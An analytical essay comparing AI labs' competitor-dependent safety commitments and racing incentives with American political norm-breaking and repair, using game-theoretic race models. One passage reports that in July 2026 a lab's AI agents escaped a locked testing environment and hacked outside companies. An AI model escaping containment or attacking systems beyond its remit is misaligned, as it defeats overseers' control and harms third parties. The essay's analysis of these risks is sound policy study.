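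OpenAI included the requirement to stay ahead of the rival expressly to avoid a race to the bottom. In practice it preserves the order of the labs but doesn't stop protection from falling. If E fell to 20%, the others could follow it to 21%. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn for *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) that the clause was a sign of such a race to come and that competitive pressure really governs the company's decisions. The example supports his claim about the race, though a lab that took the condition on overall risk seriously would stop well before falling to 41%.

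### Sudden collapse and slow accumulation

If one lab defects and the others respond at once, standards could fall quickly, as they do in the table. Williams and colleagues think this is possible in such a competitive market unless a government steps in. A rapid fall would at least be visible, and might provoke a public backlash.

They also describe a slower decline in which each lab relaxes its commitments a little and correctly judges that its own contribution is small. If each step raises total risk by 5%, ten steps raise it by 63%, because the increases compound. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has called this problem "risk creep".

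A baseline that moves with the market hides the slow decline, because each new comparison includes the earlier weakening. Comparing each step with a fixed year would reveal the full 63%. Both OpenAI and Anthropic use fixed years to define some dangerous capabilities. OpenAI asks whether a model helps a novice make a biological weapon more than the tools of 2021 would, and Anthropic gives the best models of 2023 as an example of its baseline for new kinds of weapon. OpenAI's competitor clause sets no fixed date for judging whether overall risk has increased.

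Unlike tit-for-tat, the clause also has no provision for recovery. None of OpenAI's conditions requires it to restore its safeguards if the rival improves.

### Has anyone used a downward clause?

As of December 2026, no lab appears to have publicly invoked a clause that makes its safety commitments depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's own conditions require it to announce doing so, and no announcement has come to light.

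A lab that announces it is removing a safeguard because of a competitor could expose itself to legal liability. Williams and colleagues suggest that the lab would find it hard to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable, because it had already recognised the risk and protected against it. Blaming the competitor might not help either. They compare this to a case in which a miner works at five asbestos mines and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the miner would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of the owners liable.

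Labs can also respond to rivals in less visible ways. OpenAI's advisory group can consider other labs' deployments when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient, and any lab can rewrite its framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026. So even if no lab has publicly invoked a clause about rivals, that is weak evidence that rivals' standards have had no effect.

### Matching upwards

In its 2026 policy, Anthropic also promised to try to match rivals that have better safeguards. The commitment, which it calls "general upleveling", applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguard reduces one of Anthropic's priority risks significantly more than Anthropic's own equivalent does, and when it could introduce something similar at comparable or lower cost. It will then make "a significant effort" to meet or exceed the competitor's standard, but will not necessarily delay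 a model to do so.

Mistakes about a rival are much less serious under a commitment to match stronger safeguards than under a downward clause. A lab that overrates a rival's safeguards and tries to match them wastes some money, but one that underrates them and relaxes its own puts other people in danger. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether its commitments about competitors apply, and says they will work better if other labs show clearly what they are doing.

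Because of the cost condition, the promise covers a better filter that any lab could build for a similar price, but not a measure that would cost Anthropic much more than it cost the rival. The promise also doesn't deal with the lab whose protections are weakest. In the table, when the four more careful labs all rise to 100%, the unblocked share falls only from 18% to 12%, because most of the unblocked requests were already going through Lab E. If every attacker uses E, the unblocked share stays the same whether the other labs match upward or downward.

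Lab E would need a reason of its own to improve, and Anthropic's chief executive thinks competition can supply one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies became much more interested in the practice after a few recruits had done so. He sees similar effects with customers and the media, and calls the process a "Race to the Top", though he accepts that commercial pressure towards lower standards is very real. Amodei is an interested party and gives no figures, but the mechanism is plausible for practices that candidates can see and care about. It is probably weaker for safeguards that a lab keeps secret.

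Two further commitments in Anthropic's policy concern "highly capable" models, broadly those that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This obligation ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make the same argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, again delaying if necessary.

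Neither commitment applies if even one competitor has a highly capable model and poor safeguards, so the least careful lab has almost as much influence as it does under a downward clause. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in circumstances they don't cover, but it does not promise to.

These commitments may soon matter in practice. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The policy ties that threshold to its definition of highly capable models. Anthropic based the decision on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, and did not consider its newest released model to have met the threshold. It was still evaluating the implications.

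## Which mechanisms of political escalation carry over to AI labs

A competitor clause makes one lab's safeguards depend on another's, much as one party's forbearance depends on its opponent's. If labs' promises fail the way Senate customs do, the threat of an answer in kind might also protect them. That argument has five premises:

1. Labs kept their safety commitments because they expected rivals to keep theirs.
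2. When one lab breaks or drops a commitment, this causes others to do the same.
3. The others' answer hurts the lab that went first, so the prospect of it can deter.
4. The same rivals will meet again many times.
5. Labs can see when a rival has broken a commitment.

Standards can unravel from lab to lab if only the first two are true. Deterrence needs the other three as well.

### Did labs hold back because they expected rivals to?

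Sixteen companies made their promises together at Seoul, and for several months in 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that whether it used its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international way to slow development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the signatories thought no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

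Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, when no rival had one. A lab that moves first must have a reason other than matching a rival, such as thinking the tests worth running, wanting to attract staff and customers, or hoping to shape a future law. OpenAI also showed restraint in July 2026, after its agents escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training. The pause was a response to an accident, and nobody has reported that it depended on a rival pausing too.

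Anthropic may have moved first because it expected other labs to imitate it, and they may have done so, as a defender of the analogy could argue. But the company's 2026 policy suggests a narrower premise, that expectations about rivals matter much more for burdensome promises than for easier ones, because the measures it turned into industry-wide recommendations were the most burdensome.

### Does one lab's retreat cause the next?

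The order of events fits contagion. Google DeepMind made its commitments conditional in February 2025, OpenAI added its competitor clause in April, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. But Anthropic justified its change by what rivals might do if it stopped, not by a promise that one of them had broken. The labs gave technical reasons for most of the other retreats.

Precedent also has less force among labs than in the Senate, because a lab can rewrite its own framework without a rival's example. But when a rival weakens its policy, that protects a lab from some criticism, because critics have one fewer strict policy to compare with the lab's own.

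The labs could also be retreating from safety norms separately, under the same outside pressure from investors and new competitors. Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to AI, along with a record one-third of the country's wealth. A lab that delays a model for safety puts some of that money at risk, whether or not a rival has misbehaved. American labs and policymakers also fear that a slowdown at home would give the lead to China, where models with downloadable weights are closing the gap.

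Governments have pushed in the same direction, though not steadily. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that the US government's AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. In May 2026, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described a sharp change from putting rapid innovation ahead of guardrails to beat China. By the end of September, the message was mixed again. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the White House's terms for the labs as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

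The Pentagon applied pressure more directly. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. According to Axios, the Pentagon responded by cutting its use of Claude, Anthropic's model, and labelling the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI agreed to supply models for use on classified networks. OpenAI says it has many of the same safety worries, but critics think the deal still allows a wide range of military uses, including surveillance of Americans. The Next Web reported that a federal appeals court upheld Anthropic's supply-chain risk label in September 2026.

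The pressure in this sequence came from a customer, so no lab had to break a norm to start it. A customer that can turn to the supplier with the fewest conditions weakens every supplier's conditions. The Future of Life Institute found that four labs reversed their bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. Pressure from a common buyer explains this at least as well as labs copying one another. The dispute is a poorer explanation for why Anthropic dropped its pause at about the same time, because work on that policy change had begun a year earlier.

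To separate contagion from shared pressure, researchers would have to see whether one lab's retreat from stricter rules makes retreats at other labs more likely when pressure from investors, competitors and governments stays the same. Nobody can do this precisely, because there are only a handful of labs and those pressures have changed constantly. The distinction matters for restoring stricter rules, because if shared pressure is the main cause, one lab's return to them won't bring the others back.

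Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute thinks the labs created the pressure themselves. He told Axios that they had stalled meaningful regulation for years and that "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place". *Against racing to AGI* offers some support, noting that OpenAI has opposed particular rules, such as limits on using copyrighted material, by arguing that they would hurt the United States in its race with China. But a copyright dispute is weak evidence about safety law, and for much of this period the government also wanted fast development.

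The charge is more convincing about the broken promises than about the race. A law requiring labs to keep their 2023 commitments would have stopped them from editing those commitments away, but it might not have slowed them down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* simulates a rule that makes every lab spend 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5%. The labs respond by raising the share of computing power they spend on capabilities from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe still falls, from 75% to about 54%, but adding a common speed limit would cut it to about 4%. These figures are illustrative and depend on assumed inputs, and comparing the two results is more useful than either number alone.

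### How a race lowers safety without any breach

A new competitor can make every lab less careful even if all of them keep their word. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of why. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. It succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

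Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are n teams and that none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is ε × se/μ. The cost is the extra chance of disaster if the team wins, which happens one time in n, so it is ε/n. The team stops cutting when the two are equal:

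s = μ/(en), with a maximum of 1.

If μ and enmity (e) are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2, which gives a 50% chance of disaster, while five teams choose 1/5, which gives an 80% chance. Halving enmity reduces the chance of disaster to zero with two teams, but only to 60% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues describe a "ratchet effect" in which each team trims its precautions slightly in response to the others, until no team gains from another cut. This is matching, since no team is trying to punish anyone. A political spiral can continue for as long as either side can find a new rule to break, but these teams settle at a level of precaution that may still be very dangerous, and that depends on the importance of capability relative to safety (μ), the enmity between teams (e) and the number of teams (n).

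*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models the same trade-off with firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They are racing to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, adding firms shifts the industry's resources towards speed. Past a critical number, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

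Restraint can spread in this model too. If one firm convincingly commits to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down as well, and all of them may end up better off. Anthropic's old promise to pause was a poor test of this result, because the company could rewrite it at any time. A commitment that rivals can rely on would probably need outside enforcement, such as a contract or a regulator.

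However, rivals do not always respond to restraint with restraint. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* compares the prize for winning with the value that a lab keeps even if it loses. When N labs start level and one slows slightly, the others slow too only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times that value, which is 3 times for three labs and 15 times for five. If the prize is below this threshold, the others speed up. In the paper's central case, there are three labs and the prize is exactly at the threshold, so the others do not respond to a small slowdown by one lab, but they slow somewhat in response to a large one.

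### Does the answer hurt the lab that went first?

When Democrats filibustered Neil Gorsuch, they were trying to deny Republicans a seat on the Supreme Court. By contrast, if lab A weakens its filters and lab B responds by weakening its own, lab A loses at most a small commercial advantage. Most of the harm falls on lab B's users and on the victims of anyone who misuses its model. A catastrophe would also harm labs that had kept all their promises.

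*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing for a dangerous military technology. Each state invests less in safety when the loser's precautions affect the chance of disaster as well as the winner's, because part of the benefit goes to its rival if the rival wins. By the paper's formula, if neither state knows its capability, enmity is 0.9 and both contribute equally to the danger, safety can fall to 55% of what it would be if only the winner's precautions mattered. AI labs are closer to the case where the loser's precautions also matter, since a model from a lab in third place can also do harm.

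Threatening to race is a better deterrent than threatening to weaken safeguards. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to advance their capability. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, slower than a firm's top speed of 1. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

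Suppose both firms keep pace with safety research, and each will race forever if the other ever breaks away. If the hazard above the safety line is a constant λ, this arrangement can hold only if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

With g = 1/2, α = 2 and β = 1, values from one of the paper's illustrations, the threat to race can deter a rival only if the hazard is at least 0.5. Below that, both firms earn more by racing than by pacing themselves. Between 0.5 and 1, the firms could settle into either racing or restraint. Above 1, a leading firm gains from slowing down for a while even against a rival that always races.

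The threat to race in response works in the middle range because a racing rival takes profits from the lab that raced first and adds to a danger they both face. It is also believable, since a lab that sees its rival racing would want to race anyway. The premise therefore holds better for the pace of development than for filters or tests, but only if the labs' leaders believe a disaster is likely enough to threaten their own profits. Dropping a biology filter seldom creates that kind of risk for a rival.

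Labs can also penalize a rival without lowering any standard of their own:

- **Public accusation.** A lab could publish evidence that a competitor skipped a promised test. So far watchdogs have done most of this work, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI, Google and xAI. California's law gives such accusations more weight, because a regulator can follow them up.
- **Hiring away staff.** Researchers who care about safety can leave for a stricter lab. Amodei's account of recruits who told other companies why they had chosen Anthropic suggests that employers notice. It describes persuasion through recruitment, though, and not a deliberate penalty for a breach.
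- **Lost customers.** Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's App Store download charts in the days after it stood up to the Pentagon. The same customers could presumably punish a lab that gave way, but a few days of downloads say little about businesses with large contracts.

None of these requires exposing the public to a new risk, so they are much better responses to a breach than matching it. But they are unreliable. In the Pentagon dispute, the lab that kept its restrictions received the largest penalty.

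Penalties may even backfire against a lab that is already behind. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model two hostile states racing to deploy a risky technology. A state that is far behind has little to gain from cutting corners, but one slightly behind that badly wants to win will gamble on a less safe version. If labs behave similarly, hiring away a struggling competitor's best staff could make it more reckless, unless the loss put it out of the race.

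### Will the same rivals meet again?

Political parties compete again at every scheduled election, so a majority that breaks a norm has reason to worry that the next majority will retaliate. AI labs have no guarantee of another chance to compete. If a lab's models become good enough to do most of its research, a small lead could grow until nobody can catch up, and a rival's retaliation would come too late to matter.

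On the other hand, labs release models much more often than countries hold elections. With the payoffs used earlier for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least 2/3, which means three rounds on average. At one major release every four months, three rounds take a year. Even labs that expected a winner within a few years would have enough releases ahead of them for the threat of retaliation to work.

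This assumes that every round is equally important. A shortcut just before one lab takes a permanent lead would be worth far more than one on an ordinary release. If the reward for defecting against a cooperator rises from 5 points to 6, the required chance of another round under tit-for-tat rises from 2/3 to 1, so cooperation holds only if another round is certain. (Under Grim Trigger, which responds to one defection by defecting forever, the required chance would be 3/5.) Labs might thus cooperate through many minor releases and stop when the stakes are highest.

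In race models, the same concern appears as "decisiveness", which measures how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a state's performance is its capability minus its investment in safety. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, 65% if it is 6, and over 99% if it is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous because sacrificing a little safety then gives a large advantage.

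They illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so it was unclear how much extra effort would help. American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing key results. By 1942 the United States could forecast the remaining work quite accurately. It spent heavily on the project and later went ahead with the Trinity test, even though some scientists still worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

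The results in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also depend heavily on how decisive the contest is. In the paper's central case, a lab one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins the prize 55% of the time. If a head start counts for half as much, each lab cuts the share of its computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to 8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. But the paper sets the importance of a head start to fit an assumed pace of racing, so it does not measure how decisive the real contest is.

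In Fudenberg and Koh's model, neither firm ever wins outright. Both keep earning profits unless a disaster occurs, which is partly why the threat of future racing restrains them. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, one team wins and the game ends, so racing can't be punished later. Whether deterrence can work among labs depends heavily on which assumption is closer to the truth. Customers can switch to a better AI system released later, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's assumption. Anthropic's statement in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for automated AI research makes Armstrong and colleagues' assumption more plausible than it was a year or two ago.

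### Can labs see each other's breaches?

Many commitments are too vague for outsiders to check, and a rival may not learn which tests a lab ran before release. Models that a lab uses only internally are even harder to observe.

Fudenberg and Koh add this secrecy to their model by letting a firm see its rival's progress only after a delay L, when the rival deploys its AI model. A firm that breaks away can then race unnoticed during the delay and build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds. If the danger is moderate, firms keep holding back only if the delay is short enough. With the values above (a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.6), the longest workable delay is about 0.09 in arbitrary units of time. At a hazard of 0.9 it is about 0.61, so firms that fear disaster more can tolerate a delay about seven times as long.

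To shorten the delay, Fudenberg and Koh suggest that labs let an outside evaluator such as METR follow their internal research. A government could do something similar, but the US government has chosen a less open method. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House did not plan to publish its framework for pre-release vetting of frontier models. Participation was voluntary, and only participating companies would know the details. They might learn enough to judge one another, but customers, journalists and watchdogs would not know which rules a lab had agreed to.

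More information can make a race more dangerous, because a team that learns its rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners. By Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, the chance of disaster for two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2 is zero if the teams know nothing about capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and about 42% if each knows both.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that whether public knowledge of competitors' capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge depends on decisiveness. Competitors take more risks if they learn that they are close, and can relax if they learn that they are far apart. In one of the paper's worked cases, public knowledge is more dangerous only when decisiveness is above about 6. The paper also gives an example of secrecy making things worse. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile force, and the United States, believing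 it was far behind, built quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

These results do not contradict Fudenberg and Koh's. Armstrong's teams and Emery-Xu's states compete only once, so information can affect how hard they race but cannot help them enforce a bargain. In a continuing relationship, a lab that can see a rival breaking away can respond in time. Labs would probably be safest sharing evidence that they are keeping their commitments while revealing as little as possible about who is ahead. That is difficult when the commitment is about the pace of development, because evidence that a lab is keeping it would also reveal much about the lab's position in the race.

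### Five labs instead of two parties

Politics in the United States mostly involves two parties, but at least five companies compete near the frontier of AI. More players means more chances for something to go wrong. Suppose that each lab has a 5% chance per quarter of a real or apparent breach, such as a missed test or a disputed reading of its own framework. Five labs over four quarters have 20 chances, so the probability of at least one breach in a year is

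1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If each player had an independent 5% chance of a breach each quarter, the chance of at least one breach in a year would be 34% for two players. For five labs over two years, it would be 87%. Even if each lab cut its quarterly risk to 1%, the chance of at least one breach among the five in a year would still be 18%.

The calculation assumes that the labs' breaches are independent. If a shared pressure made all five labs slip at once, the annual chance of a slip would be only 19%, but each slip would involve the whole industry. The 5% figure is also invented. Even so, any arrangement among five labs has to survive apparent breaches fairly often. If the labs carried out a threat to abandon it forever after the first one, it would probably end within a year or two.

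Ordinary tit-for-tat also does badly in a group. Suppose each of five labs cooperates unless another lab defected in the last round, and lab A defects once by mistake. In the next round the other four defect, while lab A cooperates because no other lab had defected. Every lab has now seen another one defect, so all five defect in the following round, and they keep defecting even after one of them cooperates by accident. Two labs would instead have taken turns defecting, and a single accidental cooperation could have ended the cycle.

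The labs could agree to respond only when at least two others defect. One mistake would then do no harm, but one lab could also cheat without penalty. Accusations and lost customers avoid this problem because they can be aimed at the offender. Weaker safeguards or a faster race, by contrast, affect every lab, including the three that are neither the offender nor the lab responding to it.

### What each mechanism needs

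| Mechanism | What it needs | Do labs meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint that depends on rivals | Each side holds back because it expects the others to | For expensive promises such as pausing, but much less for cheap ones |
| Precedent | One side's breach gives the other a tool or an excuse | Only as an excuse, since a lab can already rewrite its own rules |
| Matching | A lower standard gives an advantage that rivals can copy | Probably, though labs seldom give this as their reason |
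| Shared outside pressure | The same forces push every competitor | Yes, from investors, new competitors and governments |
| Retaliation through weaker safeguards | The response hurts the first offender | Mostly no, because users and the public bear the cost |
| Threat of renewed racing | Leaders fear a shared disaster, notice a breakaway quickly and expect no final winner | Uncertain on all three counts |
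| Accusation, hiring and lost customers | Staff, buyers or regulators notice a breach and act on it | Sometimes, with little evidence so far of a lasting effect |
| Repeated encounters | Rivals expect enough future rounds of similar importance | Releases are frequent, but one lab might win for good |
| Detection | Clear rules and visible conduct | Partly for released models, and rarely for internal ones |
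| Echoes after a mistake | Each side answers apparent breaches in kind | No clear case yet, but five labs would recover less easily than two |

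## How broken political norms have been repaired

American politicians have had to find ways out of several cycles of retaliation, while no such cycle among AI labs has yet ended. The politicians have tried truces, constitutional amendments and neutral commissions, and one long fight over electoral maps ended without anyone deciding to end it.

### Anti-hardball

Appeals to restore a norm usually ask both sides to behave better, which is difficult when each expects the other to cheat. Pozen (2019), in *Hardball and/as Anti-Hardball*, looks for measures that require less trust. He calls a measure anti-hardball if it makes constitutional hardball by either side less likely. Such a measure can remove opportunities for hardball or reduce what a side can gain from it.

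Independent commissions that draw electoral maps take away legislators' opportunity to rig them, so neither party has to count on the other's restraint.

Pozen favours a proposal that would lower the stakes of each Supreme Court appointment. Justices now serve for life, so the timing of one death or retirement can give a party a seat for a generation. Under the proposal, a new justice would join the Court every two years and move to a senior role after eighteen. The Court would keep nine active justices, and every president would fill two seats per term. Pozen thinks Congress might be able to do this by ordinary law, and that later majorities would find it hard to undo.

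His other main example is voting reform. Automatic registration, more early voting and protection against wrongful removal from the rolls would leave the parties with fewer rules to manipulate.

Pozen suggests imagining that both parties had to write the rules without knowing which of them would hold power. He suspects that most politically engaged people would then choose a redistricting commission. His main doubt arises because real politicians do know who holds power. In 2019, easier voting would have helped Democrats for a while, so Republicans could be expected to fight it, and Democrats might have had to abolish the filibuster to pass it. Republicans held the Senate and the presidency, so they had no reason to give up the existing system of Supreme Court appointments either. They might have become interested only if Democrats were about to win power and were seriously discussing adding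 justices.

Anti-hardball may require hardball, or a believable threat of it. Pozen thinks that packing the Court would be dangerous whatever the justification, and that the value lies in the threat. But a party loses some leverage if it admits that it is making an extreme demand only to reach a moderate settlement. Pozen also doubts that the ideal amount of hardball is zero, since some norms should be abandoned.

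### A truce among fourteen senators

The Senate's truce of 2005 left in place both the reward for breaking norms and the opportunity to do so. The Republican leader, Bill Frist, had proposed a guaranteed vote on every judicial nominee after 100 hours of debate. The Democratic leader had refused any limit on the filibuster, and Frist was about to end judicial filibusters by majority vote. On 23 May, the day before the expected showdown, seven senators from each party signed the agreement described in *The “Memorandum of Understanding”* (Oleszek 2005). Journalists called them the Gang of 14.

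The group's seven Republicans and seven Democrats had enough votes to defeat either leader. Republicans held 55 seats, and Frist needed 50 votes plus the vice president's tie-breaker, but he had only 48 without the group's Republicans. Democrats and an allied independent held 45 seats and needed 41 votes to sustain a filibuster, but they had only 38 without the group's Democrats.

The seven Democrats agreed to end debate on three of the five most disputed appeals court nominees. They would filibuster later nominees only in "extraordinary circumstances", and each signatory would judge what that meant. In return, the seven Republicans would not support Frist's proposed rule change. The deal covered the Congress that ended in January 2007.

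The signatories wrote that their understanding rested on "mutual trust and confidence" (Scoop, *Memorandum Of Understanding On Judicial Nomination*). Frist had not signed it, and the next day he told the Senate that his option remained on the table and that he would not hesitate to use it (Congressional Record, 2005).

Democrats made the first concession. The Senate confirmed Priscilla Owen, whom they had blocked for four years, within two days of the agreement, and the other two nominees within weeks. That autumn President Bush nominated Samuel Alito to the Supreme Court. Two of the Republican signatories, Lindsey Graham and Mike DeWine, said they would support the rule change if Democrats filibustered him. Their votes would have raised Frist's total from 48 to 50, enough to pass it. All fourteen signatories then voted to end debate on Alito, and the motion passed 72 to 25.

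Confirmation Tales' *Senate Democrats Quickly Sour on Gang of 14 Agreement*, which is unsympathetic to the Democrats' position, credits the threat with restraining them. The vote count makes this plausible, though several moderate Democrats had little desire to filibuster anyway. Either way, Democrats kept the right to filibuster on the condition that they rarely use it.

*Extraordinary Circumstances* (Gerhardt and Painter, 2011) reports that the agreement held for the rest of Bush's presidency. It was easier to keep in his last two years, because Democrats had won the Senate in 2006 and no longer needed a filibuster to stop a judge. By 2011, five of the fourteen senators who made the agreement had left the Senate. Two had lost elections, one had retired, one had joined President Obama's cabinet and one had died.

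In May 2011, all the Republican signatories of the 2005 deal who were still in the Senate voted to sustain a filibuster against Goodwin Liu, an Obama nominee to an appeals court. Graham had said in 2005 that ideological attacks were not an extraordinary circumstance, but he opposed Liu as an "ideologue". The vague phrase had made it possible for fourteen senators to sign the deal, but it also meant that nobody could show that one of them had broken it. Gerhardt and Painter proposed a clearer standard and a hearing within 90 days of each nomination. In 2013, Democrats ended the 60-vote requirement for most nominees.

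### Writing the two-term custom into the Constitution

George Washington stepped down after two terms in 1797, and for more than 140 years no president served a third. Ulysses Grant sought his party's nomination for a third term in 1880 and lost it. Theodore Roosevelt, who had served most of William McKinley's second term and then one of his own, ran again in 1912 and lost the election. Franklin Roosevelt broke the custom by winning a third term in 1940, with Europe at war. He won a fourth in 1944 and died the following April.

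Republicans responded by changing the law. They won control of Congress in 1946, and in March 1947 Congress sent the states the Twenty-second Amendment, which bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. Republicans voted for it as a bloc, and some Democrats joined them. By February 1951, enough states had ratified it for it to take effect.

Hardly anyone in office lost anything by the Twenty-second Amendment. Roosevelt was dead, and the amendment exempted the sitting president, Harry Truman. Many Republicans surely meant it as a rebuke to Roosevelt, but in 1947 they could not know which party would produce the next president popular enough to win three times. The first president it barred from running again was a Republican, Dwight Eisenhower. The amendment comes close to the bargain Pozen imagines between parties that don't know which of them will hold power.

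The two-term custom was also unusually easy to codify because terms are easy to count, whereas the Gang of 14 could not agree on which circumstances counted as extraordinary. The amendment has lasted 75 years despite repeated proposals in Congress to repeal it.

The Twenty-second Amendment is a weaker precedent for ending a spiral of retaliation. Only Franklin Roosevelt had broken the two-term norm, and no Republican had responded by seeking a third term, so Congress had no cycle to stop. An amendment also needs the approval of two-thirds of both chambers and three-quarters of the states, which is far harder to get when the parties are evenly matched and hostile.

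### Handing the maps to a commission

Redistricting commissions are the form of anti-hardball that researchers have measured best. A common measure, the efficiency gap, compares how many votes each party wastes, either in seats it loses or beyond what it needs to win. Good Authority's *Redistricting commissions draw fairer districts than politicians do* reports that maps drawn by one party had an average gap of about 10% in that party's favour, while maps from commissions, courts and divided governments averaged close to zero.

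That comparison could mislead if the states that adopt commissions were fairer to begin with. McCartan, Kenny and colleagues (2026), in *Redistricting Reforms Reduce Gerrymandering by Constraining Partisan Actors*, try to avoid this problem. They treat each state's procedure as a game in which players propose maps, veto them or take them to court, and they score each procedure by how far one party could tilt the result. Michigan's score fell from the highest in the country to zero when it adopted a commission whose members are chosen partly by lottery. They then compare how maps changed between the 2010 and 2020 redistricting rounds in states that reformed and in states that did not. To allow for voters moving or changing their minds, they measure every real map against computer-drawn maps that ignore party.

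Replacing a one-party legislature with an independent commission reduced unearned seats by about half a seat per state. That is substantial because a congressional gerrymander usually gains a party less than one or two seats in a state. The share of competitive seats rose from 25% to 38%. McCartan and colleagues lacked the data to check whether states that made this change were already diverging from those that didn't before 2010, and a more flexible statistical model gave smaller effects.

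A commission's design matters a great deal. In Ohio the parties keep some control, and in New York politicians can still reject the commission's map. SCOCAblog's *California knows how to avoid partisan gerrymandering* found that 70% of the maps from politically appointed commissions favoured one party, while those from independent commissions in four states were all neutral. However, its test misses smaller biases. *Widespread Partisan Gerrymandering Mostly Cancels Nationally, but Reduces Electoral Competition* (2022) found some Democratic bias in the congressional map that Michigan's commission drew.

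When a state adopts a redistricting commission, its majority party gives up the chance to draw the map in its own favor. If all states did this together, the parties' losses would partly cancel out, but states have acted one at a time, and many of the larger ones that reformed were Democratic. California's commission drew the state's maps in 2011 and 2021. The contest with Texas, which had never adopted such a commission, then led California's voters to bypass theirs.

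A national rule would fix that, and Pozen notes that Congress has broad authority over congressional elections. But McCartan and colleagues estimate that Michigan-style commissions in every state would give Democrats about eight more seats on average. They warn that this is an extrapolation and that commissions won't always favour Democrats, but a Republican who believed the estimate would have good reason to vote against a national rule. Griffiths (2026) reported in *The Gerrymandering Arms Race Is Breaking Democracy—and Congress Knows It* that by July 2026 a bipartisan group in the House wanted to stop opportunistic redrawing.

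State laws offer less consistent protection. New York bans mid-decade redrawing of its congressional map unless a court orders a change, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mid-Decade Congressional Redistricting*, though its legislature has begun to loosen the ban. North Carolina's ban covers only state legislative maps, and the state redrew its congressional map in 2025. Griffiths (2026) writes in *Are Missouri Republicans Going to Attempt Another Gerrymander?* that when Missouri's voters rejected their legislature's new map in November 2026, they also restricted its power to pass a similar one. Colorado's voters, however, rejected a measure meant to keep their state out of the redistricting contest, according to Stella (2026) in *Colorado voters reject mid-decade redistricting restrictions*.

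### How the nineteenth-century map wars ended

States redrew their congressional maps far more often in the nineteenth century than they do now. In New Jersey, the Whigs passed a map that favoured them in 1843, Democrats replaced it in 1845, and the Whigs replaced that one in 1847. Ohio once held six consecutive congressional elections under six different maps. In 1886, Ohio's Republicans expelled four Democratic state senators over alleged election fraud, which gave them firm control of the chamber. They then passed a map that turned their 10–11 minority in the state's congressional delegation into a 16–5 majority.

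The fullest account is Engstrom's *Partisan Gerrymandering and the Construction of American Democracy* (2013). In the chapter *The Strategic Timing of Congressional Redistricting*, he analysed 828 legislative sessions between 1840 and 1900 in which no change in a state's number of seats forced a new map. A party that had just taken over from its opponents and inherited a map they had drawn redrew it about 25% of the time, compared with 3% for a party that had done neither.

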